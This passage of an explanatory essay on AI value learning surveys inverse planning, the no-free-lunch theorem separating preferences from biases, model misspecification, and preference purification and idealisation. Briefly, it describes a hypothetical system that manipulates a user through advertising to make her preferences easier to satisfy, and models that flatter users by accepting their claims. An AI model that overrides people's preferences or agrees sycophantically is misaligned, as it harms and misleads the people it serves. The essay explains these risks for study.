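Evans and colleagues list forgetting among the mental limits that such models could also include. If a woman returns to the noodle shop a week after finding it closed, a model that assumes she has perfect memory can explain her return only by supposing that she is careless or likes the walk. A model in which memories fade can explain it by supposing that she still wants noodles and has forgotten that the shop is closed. Similarly, a model that assumes amnesic patients lose track of past results could explain their repeated draws from the bad decks in the Iowa gambling task without supposing that they liked losing.

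Some distorted memories could also be modelled this way. Chan and colleagues modelled the neglect of duration with the simulated people who planned for the best moment instead of the total. A similar model, in which students follow the peak-end pattern, could explain why they chose the longer cold-water trial even if they disliked every second. But someone would first have to decide that judging a trial in this way is a mistake.

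Confabulated reports are harder to use. A report is evidence of what someone wants only if she would probably have said something different if she had wanted something else. When a person defends a choice she never made, her explanation may depend mainly on what the experimenter showed her. If she would give the same explanation whatever she wanted, the third step of inverse planning leaves the prior unchanged. Most explanations probably depend at least partly on what the person wants. In Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses, 62% of the explanations that fitted one response or the other pointed to the one the person had actually chosen. A system could use such explanations as weak evidence, but only if it knew how often people explain choices they did not make. That rate probably varies with the topic and with how much people care about it.

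This approach handles changed preferences worst, because Evans and colleagues assume that a person's preferences stay the same throughout the record. If a feed gives a user a taste for clickbait, a model with fixed preferences has to attribute her new clicks to something else, such as random error, a false belief or a weakness for quick rewards. A designer could let the preferences in the model change from month to month. The system would then estimate her current preferences more accurately, but this would not settle whether it should serve those or her earlier ones.

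Models of learning could make this problem harder to notice. Giles and Chan assume that a person's rewards are fixed and that her choices change because she is learning what those rewards are. If a user moved from news to clickbait, a system built on that assumption would infer that she had always liked clickbait and had only now discovered it. That may be true of some users, but others may have acquired the taste from the feed, and both groups would produce the same clicks.

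## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

In the inverse planning examples, researchers told the system which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, without further assumptions, a system cannot work out people's biases by watching them, however long it watches. Any record of behaviour fits every possible set of preferences if the system is free to choose biases to match.

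### Three explanations for a cup of tea

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person's policy π when p(R) = π. If a man always chooses tea over coffee, very different pairs of planner and reward function fit his policy.

| How he decides (p) | What he wants (R) | What he does (π) |
|---|---|---|
| Rationally, taking what he wants most | Tea 1, coffee 0 | Always tea |
| Anti-rationally, taking what he wants least | Tea 0, coffee 1 | Always tea |
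| By habit, taking tea whatever he wants | Tea 0, coffee 0 | Always tea |

Hardly anyone would believe that he is anti-rational, but his choices are no evidence against it, because all three explanations predict them perfectly.

The same is true of any policy and any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this by defining a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy, as the man's habit does. Because this planner is compatible with anything he might want, his behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems because they show that a method cannot learn without making assumptions.

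More observation would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows exactly what the man would do in every situation, which is more than any real system will know.

Other ambiguities in IRL are easier to deal with. Doubling the value of every drink, or adding 5 to each, leaves the man's ranking unchanged, so it does no harm that his choices cannot reveal such changes. His choices also cannot show how much he prefers tea when both drinks are on the same counter. If he is perfectly rational, an observer can find out by moving the tea farther away. If he walks three extra minutes for it but not ten, his preference is worth between three and ten minutes of walking. But this experiment does not help if his rationality is in doubt, because an anti-rational man who likes coffee and enjoys walking would do the same.

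### The cost of acting on the wrong explanation

These explanations predict the same behaviour from the man but imply different ways to help him. A robot acting on the first would bring him tea, while one acting on the second would bring him coffee. Regret measures the damage as the gap between what a policy achieves and the best any policy could have achieved.

Suppose each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, which comes from serving a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A robot with no information about his preferences can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, and no policy can guarantee less. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for a related problem with corrupted reward signals, that every policy has an expected regret of at least half the maximum under some reward function, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to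 inferred preferences. This bound describes the worst case. A robot that served tea to everyone who always chooses tea would usually be right, but only because people usually choose what they like, which is an assumption about the planner.

A mistaken explanation can also give a system a reason to change people. Suppose that serving a woman's real preferences is worth 10. The system could instead run an advertising campaign that left her pursuing something very easy to provide. That would be worth 100 if she then really wanted it, but only 9.5 by her original preferences. If the system assigns just a 1% probability to her really wanting the new thing, the campaign has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the system will run it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding her reward function. They can describe it as behaviour that has high regret by her original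 preferences, but a system can only recognise it if it already knows those preferences.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Kolmogorov complexity is the standard formal measure of how simple a theory is. It is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the theory. A simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit.

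A simplicity prior does little to rule out the anti-rational tea drinker, because it barely distinguishes between what a person wants and the exact reverse. A programmer can turn any explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the reward function. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and they add only a few bits to the explanation's length.

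Some other explanations are nearly as short as a description of the behaviour itself. Take the woman who orders salad on most evenings and pizza after a late train. Given a program for her policy, a line or two of code produces each of these:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this policy regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants most at that moment. Salad is worth 1 to her on calm evenings, and pizza is worth 1 after a late train.
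- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always takes the action she wants least.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour must reproduce it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for her policy. These three are only slightly longer than that program, so they are among the simplest that fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that a reasonable explanation, one that people would accept, is longer because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include how strong this effect is for her and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The three short explanations don't need this detail because each assumes that she makes either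 no mistakes or the largest possible mistake at every step.

Counting running time as well as length does not solve the problem. The explanation that she wants nothing takes no longer to run than her policy does. The explanation that she wants whatever she does would be slower if the planner had to check every possible action against the policy, but a programmer can have the planner recognise this kind of reward function and run the policy directly.

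### Testing the argument about simplicity

An explanation's complexity depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of a person took a single character and every other explanation took a thousand pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though ordinary programming languages seem to qualify.

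Three reviewers assessed a draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One objected that the draft called explanations "among the simplest" without specifying a margin. A margin of only 20 bits allows about a million times as many programs. The reviewer also pointed out that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the no-free-lunch theorem, and that the draft assumed without justification that a reasonable explanation is complex even once the policy is known. Armstrong and Mindermann's reply persuaded the reviewer on the last point, and the reviewer raised the paper's score.

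Even so, the published version offers this step only as a conjecture, and it has a gap. A reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, since the behaviour is complex too. If the woman's brain represents what she wants and then plans badly, the shortest program for her policy might contain her true reward function and planner. The three artificial explanations would then be slightly longer than the true one, because they would have to include it. Under a simplicity prior, ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less probable, so the result depends on which explanation is shorter, and nobody has shown which one is.

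*Preferences and biases, the information argument* is more direct, holding that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone bidding for chocolate. She prefers either milk chocolate, described as sweet, or dark chocolate, described as sour, and she may also have a bias that makes her bid more for anything described as sweet, whatever she prefers. This gives four combinations of preference and bias but only two possible behaviours, bidding more for milk or more for dark. If she bids more for milk, three of the four combinations are still possible.

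This shows why behaviour cannot identify the right combination of preferences and biases. It does not solve the problem, because every explanation of her bids, even the simplest, assumes something that the bids do not show.

Another reply is that the same argument would apply to physics, where rival theories can also fit all the data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, but an engineer could use either to build the same bridge. Preferences are different because a system that acts on them does different things depending on which explanation it uses. A commenter on the essay gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. One explanation is that he would rather give up coffee but cannot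 wake up without it. Another is that he really wants heroin, as he would if he tried it, and avoids it by mistake. Each can predict all of his behaviour, but a system would give him very different things depending on which one it used.

One reviewer objected that no experiment involved people, and that existing methods perform well enough even when they do not recover the true reward function. The second point is a fair defence of IRL as a way of imitating people, but neither point affects the no-free-lunch theorem, which does not depend on experimental results. The theorem alone shows that a system needs some assumption about how people decide. The argument about simplicity, which is less secure, adds only that a preference for short explanations is probably not enough.

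The theorem also applies to what people say. If the woman says on Thursday that she regrets Wednesday's pizza, her remark is also behaviour, and a system can predict it perfectly without treating it as true. To use the remark as evidence about her preferences, the system has to assume that she usually means what she says.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Inferring preferences from behaviour therefore requires a model of how people decide, and that model will be wrong in places. Steinhardt and Evans's *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017) describes how mistakes about a person's actions, information or plans can lead to strange conclusions about what that person wants.

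A system that learns from video can mistake a reflex for a choice. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, software that labels the blow as a choice makes the system more likely to conclude that he wanted to hit someone. Mistakes about what a person knows or believes are also common. A person who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation calls for different help. Someone who keeps forgetting her passwords will keep resetting them, and a system that assumes she has perfect memory may infer that she wants to reset them.

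Long-term plans make the problem harder still, because a wrong model can predict behaviour better than a nearly right one. Suppose a student does something boring for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the 100th. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes her real goal but gets the timing of two study days wrong predicts only 98, so a system that keeps whichever model predicts better will infer that she enjoys boring work.

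More observation can also make a system confident in a wrong answer and then return it to its initial uncertainty. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person, Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last day. After watching her relax for six days, a system that assumed near-optimal planning was very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort. When she did the task, the system attributed all her behaviour to random error, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A system that allowed for impatience never became confident that she did not care about the task.

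### How small an error can matter

Some errors are harmless. If a woman chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 3 and the system assumes β = 1, it will overstate every difference in her preferences threefold but still rank every possible plan correctly.

Other errors leave the best plan unchanged but alter the ranking of the other plans. Suppose she chooses carefully at dinner, with β = 3, and carelessly at lunch, with β = 1. Salad is better than pizza by 1 at dinner and by 2 at lunch. A system that assumes β = 1 at both meals infers a gap of 3 at dinner and 2 at lunch. It will order salad both times, which is right. But if it can arrange only one meal, it will choose dinner, although the choice at lunch matters more to her.

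Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each common model is robust to under both standards: whether the inferred reward function has the same best plans as the true one, and whether it ranks all plans the same way. The model of perfect optimality is robust to none. The Boltzmann model is robust to some, but none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong assumption about what actions lead to.

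A small error in the assumed discount rate can have a large effect because it compounds. Suppose someone is indifferent between a treat worth 1 today and a benefit in 100 days, and discounts the future by 1% a day. The benefit is worth about 2.7 to her when it arrives. A system that assumes 2% a day will infer about 7.5. If the benefit is a year away, the true figure is about 39 and the system will infer about 1,600.

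Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also measured the size of the resulting errors. They used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all plans the same way. Subtracting one reward function from another would be misleading. Raising the value of salad from 1 to 100 while pizza stays at 0 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking the same. If one function values salad at 0.01 and pizza at 0, and another swaps those values, the numbers are close but the rankings are opposite. A model is robust to a given error if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the true one. They conclude that IRL is highly sensitive, since very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement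 Learning* (2024) explains that results about a model of behaviour apply to every algorithm that uses it, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

But their distance can exaggerate the harm. Someone who is almost indifferent might choose salad 51% of the time, and a slight change in how she decides would make it 49%. The inferred ranking of the two dishes would reverse and the distance would jump from 0 to 1, but she would lose almost nothing by eating the dish she likes slightly less. The results also concern what a designer can guarantee, which may be much worse than what usually happens.

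Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They found that small errors in the model of a person could ruin an inference if chosen to do the most damage, but that under certain conditions the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that these conditions include a single best-fitting reward function, which rarely exists, and a technical property that may not hold in ordinary tasks. They also object to measuring distance by the simple subtraction described above.

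Simulations suggest that the problem matters in practice. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm to inference than switching from one bias to another. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for her to notice. Under the Boltzmann model, her choice makes sense only if the distant reward is not much larger, so the model underestimates how much she would like to have it.

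### Learning the bias from examples

Designers could have the system learn a person's biases rather than risk assuming the wrong ones. Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people who moved around small mazes containing rewards and penalties. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who pursues rewards and someone who avoids the exact opposite of those rewards behave identically, and both plan consistently. So they tried adding one of two further assumptions.

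In the first version, the system was given the person's rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. It used those to train a neural network to plan as she did, then used the network to infer her rewards in the rest. In the second version, the system was given none of her rewards but assumed that she was close to optimal. It first trained the network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit her behaviour.

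They tested both on twelve kinds of simulated people, including impatient, short-sighted and overconfident ones, with and without random errors. Each score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by acting on what the system inferred.

| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
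| Learn the planner from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn both together without starting near optimal | 2.6% |

The approach in the last row illustrates the theorem, because it was also the best at predicting behaviour. When the person was optimal, it predicted 72% of her moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. Its planner and rewards together imitated her well, but the rewards were almost useless as an account of what she wanted.

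Learning therefore worked better than guessing, though using a neural network lowered the scores. All of the approaches in the table planned with a network, which only approximates good planning. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more mixed. The exact planner, which assumed optimal behaviour, beat that network on all six kinds of people who made no random errors, even the biased ones. However, its score fell to about 9% for two of the kinds who did. An exact planner that allowed for such errors might have done well on both, but they did not report one.

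Real people would be harder to learn from. Shah and colleagues accept that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption behind both versions. A designer would also have to find thousands of tasks in which the person's true preferences were already known.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and Stuart Russell, gets further by studying a much simpler problem. Like the woman deciding whether to throw away fish, a doctor shows how she weighs one mistake against the other by the risk at which she acts. If she treats patients for a heart attack when their risk is at least 10% and sends the others home, she must think that missing a heart attack is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as bad as treating someone needlessly. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can find her threshold to any precision if the doctor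 decides enough cases close to it. Halving the error takes about twice as many decisions.

They extend this to a doctor who ignores some of the evidence, such as a test result, but makes the best decisions she can with the rest. The observer can still recover her preferences if it knows what she ignores, and sometimes even if it does not.

These results do not contradict the theorem, because they assume a good deal about the doctor, including that she knows the true risks, as the observer does. Suppose instead that she believes every risk is twice as high as it really is. She still treats patients from a true risk of 10%, but she thinks it is 20%, so she regards a missed heart attack as only 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 times as bad. An observer that does not know about her mistake will infer 9 and cannot detect the error from her decisions.

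Changing how people answer may be easier than finding a model that fits them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could bring people's expressed preferences closer to the model that a system assumes. This could make ratings easier to interpret without changing what anyone wants. But researchers still have to decide which model people should follow, and a rater who has learned to follow it may hide a preference that it leaves out.

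### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises normative assumptions. These are about which behaviour counts as an error and which as a preference, and nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. Two examples are "people are usually close to rational" and "ordering pizza because of tiredness is a mistake".

Regret is an imperfect guide to which choices were mistakes. A designer could treat a choice as a mistake if the person later wishes she had chosen differently, which would cover the pizza if she complains about it every Thursday. But people regret sensible decisions that turned out badly, and hindsight bias can convince them that they had doubts at the time. They may also fail to regret real mistakes because they have forgotten them or found a reason to defend them.

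A commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, people give less weight to the future in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The comparison can show that a bias exists, but someone still has to decide whether to trust the approval or the action. A man who approves of going to the gym but never goes may be lazy, or he may approve of it only because he thinks he should.

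Designers could also rely on judgements that people share. Most people would agree that someone who walks to a closed café did not want to find it closed. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people who agree about one another's mistakes must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* connects this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires to make sense of it. People do this to one another without effort, which may make the problem look easier than it is.

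But this agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of a well-known gambling puzzle, in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared judgement is therefore a poor guide to questions such as how much risk a person should take with her savings, even though it works well for the closed café.

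Brain data could provide evidence that is missing from behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice matches his bet, after which they will show their cards. She may want the money and think Bob probably doesn't hold those two cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If we could read the steps in her reasoning, we could see whether she estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bet because those chances were good or because they were bad.

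The steps in the example have names such as "chance of winning". A brain has no such labels, so a researcher would have to decide which activity represents a belief and which a want. The brain may also have no separate part for wanting. In practice, we would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards, but this works because we assume she would then act on what she wants.

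### What language models learn from text

Large language models may already have learned the missing assumptions from the vast amount of writing in which people explain, excuse and criticise one another's choices. Given the story of the woman and the late train, a chatbot can suggest that she was tired and would rather have had salad, even though nobody programmed it with a theory of tiredness.

Armstrong considered this possibility before today's chatbots existed. In his optimistic scenario, a designer labels a few examples of biases and preferences, and these help a system interpret everything else people have written about them, from psychology papers to novels. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The system handles cases like the labelled ones correctly but makes serious mistakes elsewhere. More text would not help, because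 the system would still read the psychology papers as records of what psychologists write instead of as information about people.

Later evidence favours the optimistic scenario for ordinary cases. In Wu's experiment with swapped AI responses, language models sorted people's explanations, with manual checks. The models had to detect when a person's stated reasons did not fit the choice in front of her. They could do this because they had both responses to compare, which a system in ordinary use may not have.

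Models have also become good at predicting what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even when prediction is perfect, so better prediction alone does not help a system identify which choices were mistakes.

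Models can also learn people's mistakes about other people. *Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' predictions with a large set of human decisions and found that the models expected people to be more rational than they were. But when the models inferred from a choice what someone wanted, their inferences closely matched people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model can agree with human judges and share their error. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may predict better. But designers who test a newer model by comparing its inferences with people's will not detect any error that both make.

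The larger difficulty is that much of this text is people's reports about themselves. A shopper who wrote about her new stockings would praise the knit and not mention where they had been on the table. A model may also have been trained on descriptions of the experiment that showed the effect of position, but that experiment shows only what influenced shoppers on average. The model still has to infer whether this shopper, who says she cares about the knit, was mistaken about why she chose them. Psychologists have tested only some of the reasons people commonly give, and for the rest a model has little evidence except more self-reports.

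Even a model that can recognise a mistaken self-report may accept it. In the three small models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the tendency to agree with users was present before training on human preferences. A meal planner with that tendency would accept a user's claim that she simply loves pizza on Wednesdays, even if it would attribute the same orders to tiredness in a story about someone else. Training it to question her more often could help, but its developers would first have to decide when it should believe her.

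That decision is also a normative assumption, and it is harder to inspect in a language model than in the earlier methods. Evans and colleagues wrote down each bias their simulated people could have, so a critic could object to any of them. In a chatbot, these assumptions come from the mix of text, the example answers and the raters' instructions. A developer could make them easier to examine by having the planner tell the woman that it treats her Wednesday pizzas as a lapse, and letting her correct it on a calm evening. Her correction would be useful evidence about the pizza, though she could be wrong about that too.

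## Whether there is a true preference beneath the errors

A meal planner that treats a woman's Wednesday pizza as a lapse assumes that she has a lasting preference for salad that tiredness stops her from acting on. People make a similar assumption when they talk about what someone "really wants". If the assumption is true, a system that corrected enough errors would eventually find the underlying preference, but otherwise even a complete account of her errors might not reveal a definite preference for the system to satisfy.

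### Preference purification

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which works only if those preferences are consistent. Experiments showed that they often are not. Many behavioural economists responded by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to work out what each person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification.

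In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) find the same approach in Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's work on "nudges". A nudge influences a choice without removing any option, as when a cafeteria puts fruit at the front of the counter. Sunstein and Thaler want nudges to make people better off by their own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention and information, unlimited ability to think, and complete self-control.

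The approach works well for some mistakes. In some energy markets, several suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It is safe to call that a mistake because the tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of anyone's opinion of them.

Often there is no independent ranking of the options against which to check a person's choices. In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who had just received a coffee mug were willing to sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Already holding a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A system acting for a student with a mug would still have to decide whether to accept $5 for it.

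### Choosing next week's snack

In *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent*, Sugden (2015) looks more closely at a similar case. Read and van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack that would arrive at a set time a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The late-afternoon group more often chose unhealthy snacks, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time.

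Suppose a woman choosing a snack for next week picks an apple after lunch but would have picked a Mars bar at five o'clock, when she was hungry. Neither her full stomach nor her hunger has any bearing on next week's snack, so her hunger is no reason to call the Mars bar, rather than the apple, the error.

One could instead say that she chooses correctly when she is as hungry as she will be when the snack arrives. If it arrives at five o'clock, choosing the apple after lunch would be the error, because she underestimates how much she will want the Mars bar. This treats her choice as a prediction, to be judged by what she wants when the snack arrives. But if she is trying to lose weight, she may choose the apple precisely because she expects to want the Mars bar. In that case, she has predicted correctly and deliberately chosen against what she will want.

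Sugden explains both choices by attention. The Mars bar gives more energy and may taste better, while the apple is healthier and more refreshing. As she gets hungrier, she pays more attention to the Mars bar's advantages. To say which choice is the error, someone would have to say how much attention each advantage deserves. An outside standard such as health could settle that, but it would replace her own judgement, which purification is supposed to respect.

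Giving every attribute equal attention doesn't work either, because the result depends on how we count the attributes. Suppose the Mars bar scores 3 points higher on energy and the apple scores 2 points higher on its effect on her weight. With equal attention, the Mars bar comes out ahead. But her weight may matter to her for both her health and her looks. If we count those as separate attributes, and the apple scores 2 points higher on each, the apple comes out ahead by 4 points to 3. Defining the right amount of attention as whatever produces her true preference would be circular, because her true preference is what we are trying to find.

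A defender of purification can reply that some states clearly impair judgement. Few people would stand by a choice they made while drunk or panicking, and a system could reasonably ignore such choices. But ordinary hunger before dinner does not impair judgement in this way, so purification would leave both the preference for the apple and the preference for the Mars bar.

### The inner rational agent

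Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent knows what it wants, but hunger, inattention and habit interfere with its choices. Economists don't literally believe this, but they have to assume something like it to expect that removing the errors will leave a complete and consistent set of preferences. They study the psychology behind the errors in detail but give no psychological account of the inner agent.

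Infante and colleagues doubt that slow, deliberate thinking could be the inner agent. They argue that deliberation evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty. There is no obvious reason why it should be able to rank every pair of options by itself.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the idea that people have true preferences beneath their errors. Its example is Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner is an imagined version of Joe with the same feelings but no limits on his knowledge, attention, intelligence or self-control. He knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. These facts may still not settle which is better, all things considered. If they don't, SuperReasoner will feel drawn to whichever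 is more prominent, as Joe does, and he makes no mistake by taking it. If rationality somehow required him to rank the two, he could make up a ranking, but that ranking would not be evidence of what Joe already wanted.

This argument shows that removing every error need not leave a single preference, though it often will. SuperReasoner could easily choose between fresh and rotten fruit, for example. A system can therefore look for a true preference in many cases, as long as it doesn't assume that one always exists.

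Infante and colleagues also accept a more modest use of the same methods, which they call regularisation. For example, a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about her health contradict one another. The doctor can adjust the answers until they fit a consistent model and then act on the result, without claiming to have discovered what she really wanted. Similarly, an economist who maps unemployment may have to give everyone one home address, even if some people have two or none. The map may be useful even though some of the addresses are arbitrary.

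Much of value learning can be understood as regularisation. A reward model trained on raters' contradictory choices summarises them in a consistent form, and a developer can use it without believing that each rater has consistent underlying preferences. But the developer decides how to resolve the contradictions, so the model is less trustworthy where the raters contradicted themselves most.

Sugden would replace preferences as the standard with people's opportunities to choose, however inconsistently they use them. This suits a shop or a cafeteria, where the customer makes the final choice. It is less helpful for a system that, like the doctor, has to choose for someone else.

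### What someone would want on reflection

Idealisation goes by what a person would want if she were well informed and had thought carefully. Unlike purification, which tries to recover preferences she already has, it may also include new ones that she would form on reflection. The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes it as aiming a system at what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. A meal planner could do something similar on a small scale by estimating what a user would order if she knew how much sugar was in her cereal bar.

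Careful reflection can go wrong if it starts from a false memory. Suppose a woman remembers that her brother never visited her in hospital ten years ago, and she has avoided him ever since. In fact he came twice while she was sedated. The more she reflects, the surer she becomes that she is right to avoid him. Someone idealising her preferences can disregard this conclusion because she is not fully informed, but they still have to work out what she would want if she were.

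If she had known about the visits from the start, she and her brother might now be close. If she finds out today, she may be sorry but have no wish to see him after ten years of hardly speaking. Both versions of her know the truth but want different things. The second seems the better guide, because she is the one who would actually have to spend time with him. A system that found the visitors' log could show it to her and let her decide. If no log exists, neither she nor the system can tell that her reflection rests on a mistake.

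People can also reach different conclusions from the same facts by reflecting on them differently. Infante and colleagues discuss how the statistician Leonard Savage examined his own answers to the Allais paradox in 1954. The paradox involves a choice between gambles 1 and 2 and another between gambles 3 and 4. The table shows the gambles as Savage set them out, using a lottery with 100 tickets.

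| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2 and gamble 4 to gamble 3, as many people do. These preferences conflict with expected utility theory, in which a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring gamble 1 means that 0.11 × the utility of $500,000 is greater than 0.10 × the utility of $2,500,000, while preferring gamble 4 means that it is smaller.

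Savage then noticed that tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice, because both gambles in each pair pay the same on them. On the other eleven tickets, the two choices are identical. So he asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and felt that he had corrected an error.

Someone else could reflect just as carefully by thinking about how each gamble might turn out. Turning down a certain $500,000 and then drawing ticket 1 would be awful, so she chooses gamble 1. In the second choice she will probably win nothing either way, and an 11% chance is hardly better than a 10% chance, so she goes for the larger prize. She knows all the odds and keeps both her first answers. A follower of Savage would say she breaks a rule of rational choice, but Savage himself thought people must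 decide by reflection whether to accept that rule. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that his way of reflecting leads to the one correct answer.

An AI system managing her money would have to pick gamble 3 or gamble 4. Its designer could choose one method of reflection, which would be another normative assumption. Alternatively, the system could act only on preferences that survive every reasonable method. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose something similar for ordinary choices. They would discard choices people make when their thinking is impaired, count a preference only if the remaining choices agree on it, and accept whatever ambiguity is left. This avoids inventing an answer, but it leaves the system with no ranking of gambles 3 and 4, or of the apple and the Mars bar.

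### When neither option is better

Such gaps may be a real feature of what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the example of someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, an extra $100 for moving ought to decide the matter, and for most people it would not. Her preferences are incomplete because she neither ranks the two options nor regards them as equal.

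Standard value learning can't represent this. If a survey makes her choose and she picks each country about half the time, the Boltzmann model assigns the two equal utility, so a system that uses it will treat the extra $100 as a reason to recommend moving. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may reverse her choice when asked again, which will look irrational to the system. This could explain some of the contradictory ratings in RLHF data.

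One proposal is to let people decline to choose and have the system learn several utilities for each person. Suppose a diner cares about taste and health, and can't trade one off against the other. Curry scores 9 for taste and 3 for health, salad scores 6 and 8, and a stale sandwich scores 4 and 2. The system can rule out the sandwich, because both of the other dishes beat it on both counts, but it leaves the choice between curry and salad to the diner. The more utilities the system includes, the less often one option will beat another on all of them, so it may leave too many options to be much help.

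Some decision theorists object that incomplete preferences leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose a woman can't rank her present job against one in another city, and still couldn't if her present job paid somewhat less. She might move to the other job, then return to her old one at the lower salary, and end up worse off than when she started. But she can avoid this by refusing any offer that is worse than something she has already given up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take this reply from the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, and conclude that rationality doesn't require a complete ranking.

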